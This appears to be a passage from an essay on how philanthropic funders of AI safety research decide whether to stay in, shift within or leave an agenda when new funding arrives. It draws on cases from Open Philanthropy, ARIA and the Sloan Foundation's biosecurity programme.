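Open Philanthropy's *Center on Budget and Policy Priorities* (2018) describes a final grant of $250,000 to an American think tank for its project on full employment, which Open Philanthropy had supported for years. The funder wrote that it still thought the work was important, but was unsure how much difference additional money made and wanted to see whether other funders might be interested. Publishing this explanation was sensible because it made other donors less likely to mistake the exit for a bad review.

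Several funders may also leave A at the same time because they have all done the same calculation. Suppose five of them each move $2.7 million from A to B. B's spending rises to $33.5 million, and its next million would add 0.021 points, compared with 0.035 in A. The result is slightly worse than if nobody had moved, although each funder would have been right to move alone.

Funders could avoid this by sharing their plans or by moving one at a time. Coefficient Giving is well placed to help because it advises dozens of other AI safety funders. But funders who take advice from the same people are more likely to make the same mistake.

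### Money that hasn't arrived

If only half of the $80 million inflow in the example has arrived, A is spending $60 million and its next million is worth 0.05 points. A funder who counted all the announced money as spending would move money to B, where the next million is worth only 0.035 points.

Announced money may never reach the work it was expected to fund. ARIA (2025) planned to give £18 million to a single organisation to host one whole part of its research programme. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency later cancelled that part when it changed direction. A charitable funder who had stayed away because of the £18 million would have overestimated how crowded the work was, even if ARIA spent the money elsewhere in the same agenda.

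Grants also last longer than a year, so relying on today's spending can mislead funders in the opposite direction. If A spends $60 million this year and $100 million next year, a small two-year grant to A averages 0.04 points per million. That still beats B, but by much less than if we counted only this year. If A's spending stays at $100 million for a third year, a three-year grant would average 0.037.

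Coefficient Giving sees an expected inflow of funding as a reason to give sooner, so that organisations are ready for it. On that view, a grant made just before the inflow can make the later money more valuable, while the same grant made afterwards might only add to a queue of similar projects.

### Teams, skills and the reward for success

When a team closes, its members may take jobs at AI companies and be expensive to replace. In the middle row of the table, moving $10 million gains 0.089 points a year. If the move closes a team that the funder later needs again, and setting up a new one costs $6 million, that cost is equivalent to losing about 0.2 points. The move would have to last more than two years to make up for that loss.

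Funders often make a last grant to ease the end of their support. Open Philanthropy gave Employ America, which campaigns for full employment, a final grant that would cover about a year of operating costs. A year gives staff time to look for other donors or jobs. An alignment team might also have time to publish its tools and write up failed experiments, which would help whoever takes over the work.

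If researchers know that a breakthrough will end their agenda's grants, they have a reason to leave their problem slightly unsolved or to shade their reports. Shading is more likely, since a breakthrough also brings them prestige and job offers. They might exaggerate how much work remains or not mention that a company has started the same project. A funder needs honest answers on both points to estimate the overlap share, so a rule of leaving after success could make the information she needs to apply it less reliable.

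The funder can reduce this problem by separating the team's reward from the agenda's budget. A team that solves its problem could receive two years of flexible money to start on another one, while new grants for the old problem stop. Researchers have to believe this promise before the breakthrough, and they will judge it by how the funder treated the last team that succeeded. This is reasoning from incentives, and the effect may be small in a field where good researchers can easily find other work.

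### Programmes that closed

Open Philanthropy looks at first like it left American macroeconomic policy because its work there had succeeded. It funded advocacy to get policymakers to give more weight to unemployment, and chose the cause partly because it was neglected. According to Open Philanthropy's *Macroeconomic Stabilization Policy*, it made 40 grants worth more than $26 million and no longer makes grants in the area.

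But Open Philanthropy attributed the decision to a change in economic conditions. In its review of 2021, it wrote that it had decided to wind down this giving in the United States after the country recovered rapidly from recession. It did not credit the recovery to its grantees or say that other donors had made its money unnecessary, and it expected to continue supporting similar work in Europe.

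Success had nearly the opposite effect on Open Philanthropy's land use reform programme, which aims to let people build more housing. Open Philanthropy had also chosen this area because it was neglected. When it reviewed the results, it found that returns had been well above its bar and that the programme had room to grow. It asked outsiders to check the analysis and considered hiring someone to lead a larger programme.

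The Sloan Foundation's biosecurity programme is closer to the pattern in premise 1. The foundation spent $44.1 million on it between 2000 and 2010, and says it succeeded in drawing attention to biological threats. American government funding for biodefence grew more than twentyfold over the same decade. The foundation gives its programme a good deal of credit for this, but the anthrax attacks of 2001 surely had a large effect too.

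The programme may have reached its planned end. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Paula Olsiewski on July 19, 2013*, the programme's director explains that Sloan usually funds a subject in ten-year cycles. An advantage of a fixed term is that researchers lose nothing by succeeding early, since the money ends on the same date either way. The disadvantage is that the funder sets that date without considering what the next grant would do.

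Olsiewski also warned that government interest fades when several years pass without a major attack, which often leaves protection underfunded. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations had left biosecurity as well. Government funding that rises after public alarm can shrink once philanthropists have left, and the same could happen to money that governments put into AI safety after a frightening incident.

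A large inflow of money can leave some needs unmet, as it did for one of Sloan's main grantees, which later became the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017) explains that the centre's reliance on government money limited its independence, and that senior staff spent much of their time raising funds and managing contracts. Open Philanthropy gave the centre $16 million over three years, including about $1.5 million a year to free staff from projects they considered less important.

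Open Philanthropy described biosecurity as a field with large government budgets but relatively little outside money for policy analysis, so the total alone would have made it look crowded. Sloan may still have been right to leave, since it moved on to related subjects such as synthetic biology, and its new grants may have done more good. But its exit suggests that before leaving a field, a funder should check whether the newcomers will pay for people who can criticise them.

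### Signs for staying, shifting or leaving

A funder will rarely know *a* or *R* well enough to calculate the best move, but she can look for signs of which choice is right:

| What to check | Stay | Shift within the agenda | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good proposals that she turned down last year | Most of the projects never happened | Popular projects found other money, but residual work didn't | Nearly all went ahead with new money |
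| Newcomers' spending | They have announced budgets but hired few people | They hire mainly for work that helps their products | They also pay for the residual work, including independent checks |
| New proposals | They are varied, and many would beat her bar in any agenda | Most make small changes to one successful method | Few would add anything that others aren't already doing |
| Grantees' plans | They have important work that they can't afford | They want to move to a neighbouring problem | They can't usefully spend more, or want to change fields |
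| The best alternative | No capable team is ready to take the money | It is the agenda's own residual work | A capable team could use the whole grant, and its last million would still do more good than in the old agenda |

The signs will sometimes conflict. If the newcomers have covered everything but no rival team is ready, the funder might have her grantmakers look for one and keep funding the existing team in the meantime. If grantees ask for more money but most of their proposals would go ahead without it, she should give more weight to what happened to the proposals than to the grantees' requests.

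The proposals a funder rejected can show her what happened without her money, but they can also mislead her. They may have been weaker, giving other funders good reason to refuse them too, or they may have struggled because her refusal put other donors off. She should look most closely at good proposals that she refused only because her staff had no time to assess them.

A partial renewal would be a better test. She could offer an established team 70 per cent of its budget, say publicly that she still thinks well of the work, and give it a year to find the rest. If other donors fill the gap with money that would not otherwise have gone to alignment, she can cut further at the next renewal. If nobody does, she can restore the grant before the team breaks up.
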